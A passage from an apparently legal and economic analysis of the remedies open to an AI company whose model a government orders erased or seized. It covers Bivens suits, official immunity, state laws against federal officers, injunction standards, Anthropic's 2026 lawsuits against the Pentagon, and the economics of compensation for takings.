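The Supreme Court supplied one itself a century later. In November 1965, agents of the Federal Bureau of Narcotics entered Webster Bivens's Brooklyn apartment without a warrant, handcuffed him in front of his wife and children, and searched the apartment. He sought $15,000 from each agent. The government replied that he could sue for trespass under New York law. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Court held 6–3 that he could sue under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Justice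 Brennan reasoned that an agent who abuses federal authority can do more harm than a private trespasser, because nobody can safely refuse him entry. Justice Harlan added that an injunction could not help a man whose home the agents had already searched, so for people like Bivens it was "damages or nothing." The dissenters thought only Congress could create such a suit.

Brennan allowed two exceptions. A court might refuse if "special factors" gave it reason to hesitate, or if Congress had provided another remedy it considered equally effective.

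The Court extended the ruling twice. In *Davis v. Passman* (1979), it let Shirley Davis sue a congressman who had fired her from his staff because he wanted a man in the job. In *Carlson v. Green* (1980), it let a mother sue federal prison officials after her son died of an asthma attack that they had treated badly. She could have sued the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but the Court thought Congress had meant to allow both kinds of suit. The Court has since largely abandoned that view.

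### How the Court stopped extending Bivens

The case closest to an AI company's situation is *Wilkie v. Robbins* (2007), in which the Court refused to let a Wyoming rancher sue federal land officials. The officials had lost a right of way across the ranch by failing to record it, and Frank Robbins, who then bought the ranch, refused to grant them a new one. He said that they responded by canceling his permits, trespassing on his land and having him prosecuted on charges that a jury quickly rejected. Justice Souter wrote for the Court that the government may bargain hard like any other landowner, and that judges could not easily say when hard bargaining had gone too far. Justice Ginsburg, one of two justices who dissented on this point, wrote that Robbins could fight each act separately but had no remedy for the campaign as a whole. The Court would also refuse to let a company sue officials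 who punished it for rejecting their contract terms.

Ten years later, the Court decided a case that arose from a national emergency. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government held hundreds of noncitizens, many of them Muslim, on immigration charges and kept some in a Brooklyn jail for months. These detainees said guards had repeatedly strip-searched them and broken their bones, and they sued the attorney general, the director of the FBI and the wardens. In *Ziglar v. Abbasi* (2017), the Court ruled 4–2 that they could not sue over the detention policy. Justice Kennedy wrote that a damages suit is the wrong way to challenge high-level policy, and that judges should leave national security to Congress and the president. The Court sent a claim over the guards' alleged abuse back to the lower courts.

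A Border Patrol agent standing in El Paso shot and killed a fifteen-year-old boy on the Mexican side of the border. In *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), the Supreme Court rejected the parents' suit against the agent by five votes to four because it involved foreign relations and border security.

*Egbert v. Boule* (2022) was much closer to the original Bivens case. Robert Boule ran an inn in Washington State next to the Canadian border. He said a Border Patrol agent had thrown him to the ground on his own property and prompted a tax audit after he complained. Six justices rejected his claim over the use of force, and all nine rejected his retaliation claim.

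In June 2025, in *Goldey v. Fields*, the Supreme Court ruled against Andrew Fields, a federal prisoner in Virginia who said that guards had beaten him in solitary confinement. The Court decided the case without hearing argument, in an unsigned opinion with no dissents. It noted that it had refused more than ten times since 1980 to extend *Bivens*.

After these cases, a judge who receives a Bivens claim applies a test with two steps.

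1. The judge compares the claim with the three that the Court allowed: the narcotics search, the congressman's dismissal of Davis, and the asthma death. If it differs in any meaningful way, the claim arises in a "new context". The official's rank, the right at stake or the statute he was acting under can each be enough.
2. If the context is new, the judge asks whether there is any reason to think that Congress might be better placed to decide whether people can sue. One reason is enough to end the case. Another remedy counts as a reason, even if it would pay the plaintiff nothing.

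The Court's main reason is the separation of powers. A damages suit takes officials' time and money and may make them too cautious, and the Court thinks elected legislators should weigh these drawbacks against the benefit. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the Court wrote in a June 2026 ruling for the technology company Cisco that "home-grown causes of action" are hard to reconcile with that separation.

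The dissenters argue that the test has become impossible to pass. In *Egbert*, Justice Sotomayor wrote that an agent who used too much force on a man's own land was doing nearly what the agents had done to Bivens, and that calling the agent's work national security did not change that. The majority had counted the Border Patrol's internal complaint process as another remedy, although Boule could not take part in it. It reasoned that Bivens suits are meant to deter officers, so another process can replace them even if it compensates no one. Fields alleged that the guards had refused to give him the grievance forms, according to SCOTUSblog.

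In his *Abbasi* dissent, Justice Breyer argued that security measures were a reason to keep damages suits available, since governments have often violated people's rights in wartime and courts have been slow to object. He also argued that a judge in a damages case rules after the crisis, with better evidence, and does not risk stopping a measure the country needs. The majority thought that the prospect of such a suit could still make an official hesitate during the crisis.

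The Supreme Court's next decision on Bivens suits could end them. Kekai Watanabe, a federal prisoner in Honolulu, broke his tailbone in a gang attack in 2021. He says Francis Nielsen, a member of the medical staff, refused to send him to a hospital, and an X-ray found the fracture seven months later. The Ninth Circuit let him sue because the claim resembled the one in *Carlson*. The Supreme Court heard Nielsen's appeal, *Nielsen v. Watanabe* (2026), on November 9. The Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court considers whether to bar victims from suing federal agents* (2026) reports that Nielsen's lawyer asked the justices to "end the Bivens experiment".

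Nielsen also argues more narrowly that the case presents a new context because Watanabe survived and could use the prison's grievance program, according to Law360's *Up Next At High Court*. Watanabe answers that he relies on the same right against the same kind of defendant. A brief supporting Watanabe questions the value of the grievance program, since the prisons recorded only 940 of 65,712 medical grievances as granted between 2014 and 2024, according to International Business Times UK's *'Stop Being a Cry Baby'* (2026). The Trump administration supports Nielsen but has not asked the Court to overrule Bivens outright.

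Three justices have previously called for an end to Bivens suits. At the argument, Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh seemed to prefer keeping the old rulings but not extending them, according to California Political Review's *Supreme Court could bar most victims from suing federal agents* (2026). Kavanaugh observed that Congress had left Bivens alone for 55 years. The choice would matter little to an AI company, because none of the three old cases can be read to cover an order to erase a model.

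### Immunity and the Westfall Act

An owner whose claim passes the Bivens test still has to overcome the official's immunity. The president has the strongest immunity. In *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982), the Court held by five votes to four that nobody can win damages from a president for official acts, even after he leaves office. The plaintiff was an Air Force analyst who lost his job after telling Congress about the rising cost of a transport plane.

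Cabinet secretaries have only qualified immunity for most of their work, so they can be held liable for violating a "clearly established" right. A right is clearly established only if earlier decisions have put the question "beyond debate". In 1970, Attorney General John Mitchell authorized a wiretap without a warrant in a domestic security investigation, and in 1972 the Supreme Court held that such wiretaps need a warrant. In *Mitchell v. Forsyth* (1985), the Court ruled that Mitchell was not absolutely immune but owed nothing, because the law had been unsettled when he acted. The Court also let officials appeal immediately when a trial judge denies them qualified immunity, which can add a year or more to a case.

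Judges created qualified immunity. The New Republic's *Why the Supreme Court's Hypocritical Stance on Prisoners Matters* objects that the Court leaves Congress to decide when people can sue officials, but protected officials from suits without waiting for Congress. The usual defense is that courts have long recognized some immunity as part of the common law. That history supports a good-faith defense better than the present rule, although Captain Little and the officer in *Bates* both lost despite acting in good faith.

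Congress has closed off the older kind of suit, under ordinary tort law. By the middle of the twentieth century, courts had given federal officials wide immunity from tort suits. In January 1988 the Supreme Court limited that immunity in *Westfall v. Erwin*, in which a warehouse worker at an army depot had inhaled a caustic dust and sued his supervisors. The decision alarmed federal employees, and within the year Congress closed off such suits with a law known as the Westfall Act.

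Under the act, when someone sues a federal employee for a tort, the attorney general can certify that the employee was acting within the scope of his job. The United States then replaces the employee as the defendant, and the suit moves to federal court if it began in a state court. A judge can review the certification, but "scope" usually includes even wrongful or forbidden acts. After the substitution, the case follows the Federal Tort Claims Act with all its exceptions. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), the Court held that the employee stays protected even if an exception means the United States owes nothing. If Harmony sued today, the government would replace Mitchell and then probably win under the exception for combat.

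The Westfall Act does not cover suits for violating the Constitution. Defenders of *Bivens* argue that Congress knew about these suits when it passed the Act in 1988 and chose to preserve them. The majority in *Hernández* answered that Congress had only left *Bivens* unchanged. Both readings fit the text, but it supports keeping *Bivens* more than extending it.

### How often these suits succeed, and who pays

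For years lawyers believed that almost nobody won a Bivens case. In 1985 a Justice Department official told Congress that people had filed about 12,000 such suits, that only 30 had led to a judgment for the plaintiff, and that individual defendants had paid in only four.

Alexander Reinert, a law professor, doubted these figures because they left out settlements. In *Measuring the Success of Bivens Litigation* (2010), he examined the court records of Bivens suits filed in five federal districts from 2001 to 2003. He found success rates from 16 percent to more than 40 percent, depending on the type of case, how far it had gone, and whether the plaintiff had a lawyer. These rates predate *Abbasi* and *Egbert*, so they are probably too high for a suit filed now. They also cover only people who sued. A commentary in Lawfare argues that constitutional violations hardly ever lead to damages, which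 can be true despite Reinert's rates if most victims never find a lawyer.

Reinert then joined James Pfander and Joanna Schwartz to find out who paid. For *The Myth of Personal Liability* (2020), they obtained Bureau of Prisons records of 171 cases, spanning about ten years, in which plaintiffs had received money. In more than 95 percent of the cases the individual defendants paid nothing, and the government paid well over 99 percent of the money. The government often settled the case as a claim under the Federal Tort Claims Act and had the plaintiff drop the claims against the individuals, which allowed a fund that Congress keeps for judgments against the United States to pay.

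The Court refuses these suits partly because of the burden on individual officers. The prison study weakens that reason as far as money is concerned, but an officer still has to live with an open lawsuit, sometimes for years. The study covers one agency and mostly small sums, and nobody has tested whether the government would also pay for a secretary who owed billions of dollars.

### State laws against federal officers

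Several states have tried to replace the missing federal statute with their own. Some already had laws that could apply to federal officers. Massachusetts has allowed suits since 1979 against "any person" who interferes with someone's rights through threats, intimidation or coercion, and California passed a similar law, the Bane Act, in 1987 (Dindial 2026, *States Have the Power to Hold Federal Agents Accountable*). A lawsuit in Maine is testing whether an older state law applies to immigration agents. The plaintiff, a civil engineer with a work visa, says that agents smashed his car window and detained him for hours (McEvers 2026, *Some states are allowing lawsuits against federal agents*).

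Most of the newer laws responded to the immigration raids of 2025 and 2026. McEvers counted seven states with recent laws by late August: Illinois, Vermont, New York, Connecticut, Maryland, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. California's legislature passed *SB 747* (2026) on August 27 and sent it to the governor.

Illinois acted first, in December 2025, with the Illinois Bivens Act, which lets anyone sue a person who "knowingly" violates the Illinois or United States Constitution while carrying out civil immigration enforcement. Officers keep qualified immunity, but courts can award punitive damages and may consider whether an officer wore a mask, according to JURIST's *Illinois restricts immigration arrests in public venues, permits lawsuits for constitutional violations* (2025).

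The federal government sued thirteen days after the governor signed the law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of Illinois* summarizes its two claims, that the state is regulating federal officers and that it is discriminating against them. Judge David Dugan refused to dismiss the case in August 2026. He wrote that law enforcement cannot do its work while weighing "the effects of conflicting state law", according to Law & Crime's *Trump-appointed judge denies state's attempt to rein in ICE*. He held only that the government's claims were plausible enough to continue, and did not strike down the law. The two sides will file briefs until March 2027.

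The discrimination claim is strong against Illinois, because its law singles out one kind of federal work. It would be weaker against a statute that applies equally to state and federal officials. The regulation claim threatens more of these laws. In April an appeals court blocked a California law that required federal agents to wear identification, after the federal government argued that the state was regulating it directly (Ding 2026, Associated Press). In a damages case, California would answer that a suit for breaking the federal Constitution imposes no new rule on federal officers, who already have to obey it.

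The officers also have their own defense under the Supremacy Clause. Lower courts hold a federal officer immune from state-law liability if the act was part of his federal duties and was necessary and reasonable, as Georgetown law professor Steve Vladeck explained to Craig in *Americans Have Never Had Less Recourse for the US Government Violating Rights*.

The Westfall Act raises a separate question that doesn't affect the government's two claims against Illinois. A suit under a state statute for violating the United States Constitution arguably falls within the act's exception for constitutional claims, but a suit for violating the Illinois constitution does not, so the United States could take the officer's place as in an ordinary tort case. Vermont's governor, Phil Scott, let a bill in his state become law without his signature in April. He worried that courts would reject it and that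 it "may give Vermonters false hope", according to Vermont Public's *New state law lets Vermonters sue federal officials for constitutional violations* (2026).

Senators Alex Padilla and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a federal version. Their bill covers violations by federal law enforcement agents, so it would help someone injured by an immigration agent but might not apply to a secretary of defense.

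### Suing the secretary over the erased model

The company in the erasure example can't get damages from the president, because signing an emergency order is an official act. The officials who watched the engineers delete the files took no part in the decision, so only the secretary is left. He can't be liable merely because he runs the department, but he set the 24-hour deadline himself, so the company can show that he was personally involved.

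The section 1500 bar on parallel suits also applies when the other suit is against a person who acted under federal authority, so a company that sues the secretary first could block its compensation claim, the one most likely to pay. But it can't wait too long to sue the secretary, because Bivens suits follow the state's time limit for personal injury claims, which is two years in California.

The simplest claim is the tort of conversion. The attorney general would certify that the secretary was doing his job, and the United States would replace him as the defendant. The Federal Tort Claims Act's exception for policy decisions would then defeat the claim. Losing that way would not stop the company from suing the secretary for violating the Constitution. A judgment under the act normally bars a suit against the employee over the same events, but in *Simmons v. Himmelreich* (2016) the Supreme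 Court held that this bar doesn't apply when a judge dismisses the claim under one of the act's exceptions.

The company could sue under the Fourth Amendment, because destroying property counts as a seizure, and under the Fifth, because the secretary gave it no hearing, which due process would normally require. A judge would first compare these claims with Bivens, in which narcotics agents searched a Brooklyn apartment. A cabinet secretary carrying out a presidential order under the Defense Production Act is plainly a new context, so the judge would then need only one reason to leave the matter to Congress. That reason could be national security, the defendant's rank or the company's right to seek compensation under the Tucker Act. It probably wouldn't matter that the compensation claim might fail, since in Egbert v. Boule the Supreme Court treated the Border Patrol's complaint process as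 a sufficient alternative even though Boule's complaint had got him nothing.

Almost any federal judge would dismiss the case at this point. If one didn't, the secretary would plead qualified immunity. The company would cite the 1952 steel mills ruling, which held that the president can't seize private industry without legal authority. The secretary would reply that his order cited a broadly worded statute, and that no court had ruled on an order to erase a model. He could also say that he had relied on what investigators told him that day. The company could answer that a reasonable official would have disconnected the servers and sealed one copy, but it would need an earlier decision on similar facts, and there is none.

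A state-law suit might last longer. The Illinois law doesn't help, because the secretary wasn't enforcing immigration law. If the company is in California, it could sue under the Bane Act, since an order backed by the threat of prosecution looks like coercion. But the act protects the rights of an "individual", and a company may not count as one. A broader state law might avoid that problem. The secretary would move the case to federal court and claim immunity under the Supremacy Clause, and a judge would have to decide whether erasing the model was necessary and reasonable. The government faces nearly the same question in a compensation case under *TrinCo*, and the company might win on it.

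The company would then have to collect the judgment. A secretary worth $50 million could pay at most 2.5 percent of the $2 billion that the model cost to train. The fund that pays judgments against the United States doesn't pay judgments against individuals. Lawyers for prison officials settled under the Federal Tort Claims Act instead, but that method works poorly when the government has a complete defense under the act. The Defense Department could choose to reimburse the secretary, but only from money that Congress had given it for such purposes. For a sum that large, the secretary would have to ask Congress to pass an act, as Captain Little did.

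## Money as a reason for courts not to stop an act

An owner with so little chance of collecting from the secretary would much rather have a judge stop the order before anyone carries it out. But one of the main reasons a judge might refuse is that the owner could get money later.

For centuries, most English courts could award only money, and a separate court, the Chancery, could order people to do something or stop doing it. The Chancery stepped in only when money would not put things right. American judges now have both powers, but they kept this rule. A company that asks for an injunction at the start of a case has to show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and that fairness to both sides and the public interest favor stopping the act. When the government is the defendant, judges treat fairness and the public interest as one question.

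Lost sales don't usually count as irreparable harm, because a later award can replace them. Courts make an exception when the losses would ruin the business, and often when the company could never recover the money. Sovereign immunity therefore sometimes helps a company that is suing the government, because it can block the company from recovering its losses.

The Supreme Court reasoned this way in August 2021 when it let the ruling against the eviction moratorium take effect, noting that landlords were losing rent "with no guarantee of eventual recovery." Three years later, the Federal Circuit held in *Darby* that landlords could sue for compensation. If *Darby* had come first, the government could have cited it as a reason to leave the moratorium in place.

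### Why courts rarely stop a taking

In January 1979, Los Angeles County banned building in a canyon where a flood had destroyed a church's campground the year before. The church wanted compensation, but under California law it first had to get the ban struck down, and could claim money only if the county kept enforcing it after that. In *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987), the Supreme Court held by six to three that if the ban had taken the church's property, the county owed money for the whole time the ban had been in force. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the purpose of the Takings Clause is "to secure compensation in the event of otherwise proper interference," not to forbid the government to take property.

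The church received no money, because a California court later decided that the ban was a reasonable safety measure and not a taking. But under the principle the church's case established, if officials seal an AI company's model and a judge unseals it after three months, the company can still claim compensation for those months, provided the sealing counts as a taking. The same reasoning also lets a government go ahead over the owner's objections if it is willing to pay.

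The Supreme Court explained this in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). Rose Mary Knick owned 90 acres in Pennsylvania with a small graveyard, and her township passed an ordinance requiring owners to open cemeteries to the public during the day. She asked a state judge to stop the township, but the judge declined to rule because the township was not enforcing the ordinance against her, so she couldn't show irreparable harm. A federal court then dismissed her claim under a 1985 precedent that required owners to seek compensation in state court first.

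The Supreme Court overruled that precedent by five votes to four. It held that a government violates the Constitution as soon as it takes property without paying, so the owner can sue in federal court immediately. Chief Justice Roberts reassured governments that injunctions against takings are "generally unavailable" because the federal government and nearly all the states let owners sue for compensation.

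The Court applied the same rule to Monsanto's pesticide data in 1984, but only for a taking "duly authorized by law." An AI company would therefore argue that the order against it is illegal and that compensation doesn't make it legal. The steel companies won on that ground in 1952, within two months of the seizure, while their mills were still intact.

*Darby* makes it harder for a company to argue that its loss is irreparable, even though the case was a victory for owners. Before *Darby*, a company could say that an illegal order would probably leave it with no compensation claim. Now the government can answer that even an illegal order supports a claim if officials acted in good faith. Its lawyers might say this to the judge considering an injunction, and a year later tell the Court of Federal Claims that the government owes nothing because the order was unauthorized, or because public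 necessity excused it.

Courts can sometimes hold a party to a position that won it an earlier case, but they are reluctant to do this to the government. So the company's lawyers should ask the government, in front of the judge deciding whether to stop the act, whether it concedes that the company can claim compensation. A refusal to concede this would be good evidence that the company might never be compensated.

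### Anthropic's two lawsuits

In the spring of 2026, two courts weighed Anthropic's losses within two weeks of each other and reached opposite conclusions. On February 27, the day of the Pentagon's deadline, the president told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Federal trial courts hear challenges under section 3252 of Title 10, but challenges under section 4713 of Title 41 must go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed a case in each court on March 9.

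The Pentagon argued in court in San Francisco that the president's and Hegseth's online posts had no legal force and so could not be causing irreparable harm, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026). Judge Rita Lin granted the injunction on March 26. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude at any time, but found that the measures went far beyond that, appeared designed to punish Anthropic for criticizing the government, and "would cripple" the company.

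The injunction was modest. The Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) required agencies to return to the position of February 27 and left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers by lawful means. Anthropic had to post a bond of $100 to cover the government's costs if the injunction turned out to be wrong. Judge Lin postponed the injunction for seven days so the government could ask a higher court to block it. The government appealed but never asked for an emergency stay.

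The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on April 8. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges refused Anthropic's request to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. They agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, since it could not recover its losses even if it won, but they described those losses as "primarily financial in nature" and gave them little weight. Anthropic had complained that it got no hearing, but the judges thought a hearing would have helped it only to keep profitable contracts. It had also complained of retaliation for its speech, but the judges noted that it had gone on speaking.

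The panel weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the burden of making the military keep dealing with a supplier it didn't want during an active conflict. It still sped up the case, and heard argument on May 19.

The panel's reasoning is awkward because it counted the losses as irreparable on the ground that nobody would repay them, then discounted them because they were only money. A loss that nobody will repay ought to count in full, whatever its kind. The panel's better reason was that the loss looked small. Dario Amodei had said publicly that the vast majority of customers would be unaffected, and there was some evidence that the dispute had been good publicity. The panel was also considering a narrower measure than Judge Lin was. It understood the section 4713 designation to cover only work for the Pentagon, while she was considering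 a ban on all commercial dealings between Anthropic and military contractors.

Judge Lin gave her final decision on August 27, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She ruled for Anthropic on its free-speech and due-process claims and held that Hegseth had exceeded his statutory authority, but she rejected a separate claim that the president had usurped Congress's powers. To get a permanent injunction, a plaintiff must also show that money damages would be inadequate. Lin found that they would be, because the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and had not rebutted evidence that the measures could cut the company's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed out that Anthropic was still speaking freely and that its valuation had risen, but she attributed both to her earlier injunction.

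Anthropic lost the other case four weeks later, on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Rao joined it, and Judge Henderson dissented. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks. The majority concluded that the statute did not require the company to have a bad motive. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, which concerned a different law.

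The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), observed that the government only had to win once to put contractors who use Claude at risk. Similarly, if an erasure order cites two sources of power, an injunction against the use of one would not prevent the erasure if the other survives.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found reasons afterward (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On November 18, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek (2026),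 *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The government's appeal from Judge Lin's first injunction was still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

The litigation concerned the government's refusal to buy from Anthropic and its pressure on others to do the same. The government did not seize or erase anything. Anthropic kept its weights, its staff and most of its customers, and lifting the ban months later could still help it. The rulings are therefore weak evidence of what a court would do about a seizure, and they may make the irreparable harm test look easier to pass than it would be in that case. Anthropic passed the test in Washington because it had no way to recover its losses. A company whose model the government is about to erase might recover its losses by claiming just compensation. The government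 would argue that this makes the harm reparable, which would give the company a weaker case for an injunction than Anthropic had, despite its larger loss.

### Stopping the erasure order

In the erasure example, the company has 24 hours. Judge Lin issued her injunction 17 days after the case was filed, and the D.C. Circuit took four weeks to refuse a stay. The company would need a temporary restraining order that evening, from a judge who had read very little about the case.

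The government's lawyers would cite *Knick* to argue that a court has no reason to block the order, because the company can sue for the value of its model. The company could reply that compensation is unlikely, since the government will later plead public necessity. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because if necessity excuses the government from paying, then in law nothing was taken, and the Takings Clause gives the company no right for an injunction to protect. The company would do better to rely on claims that don't depend on compensation, above all that no statute allows the order and that the company got no hearing.

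Courts once relied heavily on compensation after the fact. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city health inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten, and the warehouse company holding them refused to hand them over. The Supreme Court held that the city did not have to hold a hearing first, since an owner whose poultry was sound could sue the officials afterward and recover its value.

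That arrangement was fair in 1908, when an official who destroyed good food by mistake had to pay for it. Congress has since made federal officials immune from such suits, and the United States, which replaces them as defendant, would invoke the exception for policy decisions. Courts still cite the 1908 case for the rule that officials can act before holding a hearing in an emergency. The company's best argument about the lack of a prior hearing is that this rule depended on a remedy that is mostly gone.

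Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit once put the choice facing a judge into a formula, in *American Hospital Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd.* (1986). A judge should grant an early injunction if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

where P is the chance that the plaintiff is right, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Few judges do the arithmetic, but it shows what the assumption of later payment does to a case.

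Suppose the company has an even chance of being right, so that the judge only has to compare the two harms. Losing the model would cost the company $10 billion, and a court of claims would value the model at $8 billion. If the judge assumes the company will be paid the $8 billion, its irreparable harm is $2 billion, and she should let the erasure go ahead if stopping it wrongly would harm the public by more than that. If she thinks the company has only one chance in four of being paid, the expected payment falls to $2 billion and the irreparable harm rises to $8 billion. Her decision on the same order and the same danger can therefore depend on her guess about a lawsuit that nobody has filed yet.

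A company can win a restraining order and still lose its case if the judge postpones the order as a courtesy to the other side. Judge Lin's seven-day postponement did Anthropic little harm, but the same postponement here would let the 24 hours run out. An appeals court could have the same effect by suspending the order for a day while it reads the papers.

### What the judge doesn't know

The government's strongest argument against an injunction is that the judge is poorly placed to decide. She has to rely on affidavits, perhaps partly secret, about a technology she doesn't understand, and people may be dying in hospitals while she reads them. At the May argument in Anthropic's case, Judge Rao called the model "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute,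 which backs the Pentagon, makes a related complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He says that in the August ruling Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a supplier keeps control over how the military can use a vital system.

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court lifted the limits it was asked to review. It held that the Navy's need to train realistically outweighed the injury to the whales, even if that injury was irreparable, and that judges should defer to senior officers about what that training requires.

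Wrongly erasing a model costs a company billions of dollars. But if a judge wrongly blocks the erasure order and the model really is running the attack, patients could die, and no bond would make up for that either. A judge who gives the lives more weight than the billions is applying the balancing test correctly.

But Anthropic's case also shows how unreliable the government's first account can be. On March 17 Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, swore that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during a military operation. By March 24, in his next declaration, he had dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. In April the D.C. Circuit was still asking both sides whether Anthropic could affect a model after delivering it. By August, Judge Lin had recorded as undisputed that it couldn't. The courts had time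 to learn this because nothing irreversible had happened. In the erasure example, the judge would have only a declaration like the one from March 17.

The judge could take a middle course by letting the government cut off all access to the model at once, ordering the company to move the weights to a disk held by federal marshals, and holding a hearing within days. If the danger comes from people using the model, this would stop it as well as erasure would. Compliance would be no harder to check, because either order works only if the company finds every copy.

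The government could fairly object that a sealed copy of the model can be stolen, and that marshals have little experience guarding one from a foreign intelligence service. That objection is strong if a hostile state has already broken into the company's network, but weak if the attackers are criminals with a stolen password. A judge who doesn't yet know who the attackers are has good reason to seal the model first, because she can still order it erased later.

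### Stopping the takeover

A judge has more time in the control example. If section 18 authorizes the seizure, she will almost certainly refuse to stop it, because the statute provides for fair payment. If it doesn't, she can put the old directors back after a month, since a month under the administrators harms the company but doesn't destroy it.

Giving the weights and training methods to the defense contractor is different because a disclosed trade secret can't be made secret again. For that reason, judges in disputes between private companies often block threatened disclosures. The company's lawyers would do well to ask on the first day only for an order blocking the handover, and to leave the question of who runs the company for a later hearing. That request would interfere much less with military operations than the one the D.C. Circuit refused in April.

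The Pentagon would answer that it seized the company to get the model to the contractor, which needs it now. In wartime, judges who reasoned like the April panel would probably let the handover go ahead and tell the company it could sue for what the secret had been worth.

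## Whether having to pay later restrains a government

When a judge lets an erasure or a takeover go ahead because the company can sue later, only the officials can still stop it. The prospect of a large award might make them hesitate. Economists and lawyers have argued for decades about whether it does, mostly in the context of governments taking land for roads and dams.

### The economics of paying

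The usual argument for compensation is that it makes a government consider the value of what it destroys. A government that could erase a $100 billion model without paying for it might do so to avoid an expected harm of $20 billion. If it had to pay the $100 billion, it would look for a cheaper option, such as disconnecting the servers.

*The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) studies owners who decide what to build on land that the government may later want. If the government's choice doesn't depend on what the owners build, the efficient compensation is zero, because an owner who is sure of full payment has no reason to avoid building an expensive house where the government may build a dam. If the owners can influence the choice, neither full payment nor zero is efficient in general. Payment may be needed, however, when officials have "fiscal illusion", meaning roughly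 that they overlook costs that don't appear in their own budget.

The problem of the expensive house applies to AI too. Suppose a lab can build a risky model for $10 billion that would bring in $12 billion, but there is a 30 percent chance that the model will prove so dangerous that the government has to erase it. Without compensation, the lab expects to bring in $8.4 billion, less than the model costs, so it drops the project. With full compensation, it gets $12 billion either way and builds the model. It also has no financial reason to spend another $500 million on safety work that would cut the chance of erasure to 10 percent, even though that work would make the project worth doing.

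Officials will also hesitate to erase a model that runs hospital records and bank payments, whether or not they have to pay compensation. That gives a company a reason to embed its model in more places than is sensible.

Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputed the 1984 result about overbuilding. In his model, landowners authorize how much land the government acquires, and the compensation rule doesn't affect how much they invest. AI companies don't authorize emergency orders, so the 1984 result is the safer guide here.

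### Budgets and votes

The argument from fiscal illusion depends on officials caring about their budgets roughly as a firm's managers care about profits. Daryl Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, objected that governments respond to political incentives, not market ones. A firm that pays damages has less money for its owners, who can fire the managers. An official who costs the Treasury a billion dollars loses nothing unless voters notice and mind. Each taxpayer bears only a small share of the cost, while the people who wanted the project know what they got. Compensation can even make a taking easier, because it quiets the owner, who would otherwise fight hardest against it.

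Paying damages can still hurt politicians when it takes money from things that voters want, as when a town has to close a library to pay a landowner. This argument is weak for a federal agency, because most awards against the United States come out of an account that agencies don't have to fund.

### The Judgment Fund

Before 1956, Congress had to vote money for most judgments against the United States one at a time. That year it created the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation with no fixed amount, partly to reduce the interest the government owed by paying sooner, according to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *About the Judgment Fund*. In 1961 Congress extended the fund to settlements of actual or imminent lawsuits. Paul Figley, a former Justice Department lawyer, explained in *Where will money for the ‘Anti‑Weaponization Fund’ come from?* (2026) that the fund could at first pay only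 awards under $100,000. Congress raised that limit and then removed it in 1977. Figley said the fund "works automatically."

An agency can use the fund only if no other money is legally available for the award. The agency normally doesn't have to repay it, and the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Judgment Fund* lists just two exceptions, for contract disputes and for discrimination or retaliation against federal employees. This gives agencies an incentive to take property without condemning it. An agency that condemns a building through the courts has to pay from its own budget, but if it occupies the building and waits for the owner to sue, the fund usually pays. The fund would usually pay too if an agency erased a model by order and the owner sued.

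Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding the Judgment Fund* (2026) puts the fund's total payments from 2008 to 2025 at about $60 billion. The Energy Department was one of the two largest users, at more than $13 billion. Most of that went to electric utilities, because the department had signed contracts to start collecting spent nuclear fuel by 1998 and never did. Damages have been mounting for more than two decades, and the country still has no permanent place to put the waste. President George W. Bush recommended the Yucca Mountain site in 2002, and Congress overrode Nevada's veto. The Obama administration later abandoned the project even though damages were still growing, as one would expect from Levinson's theory. The case is imperfect evidence about emergencies because it concerns a failure to act.

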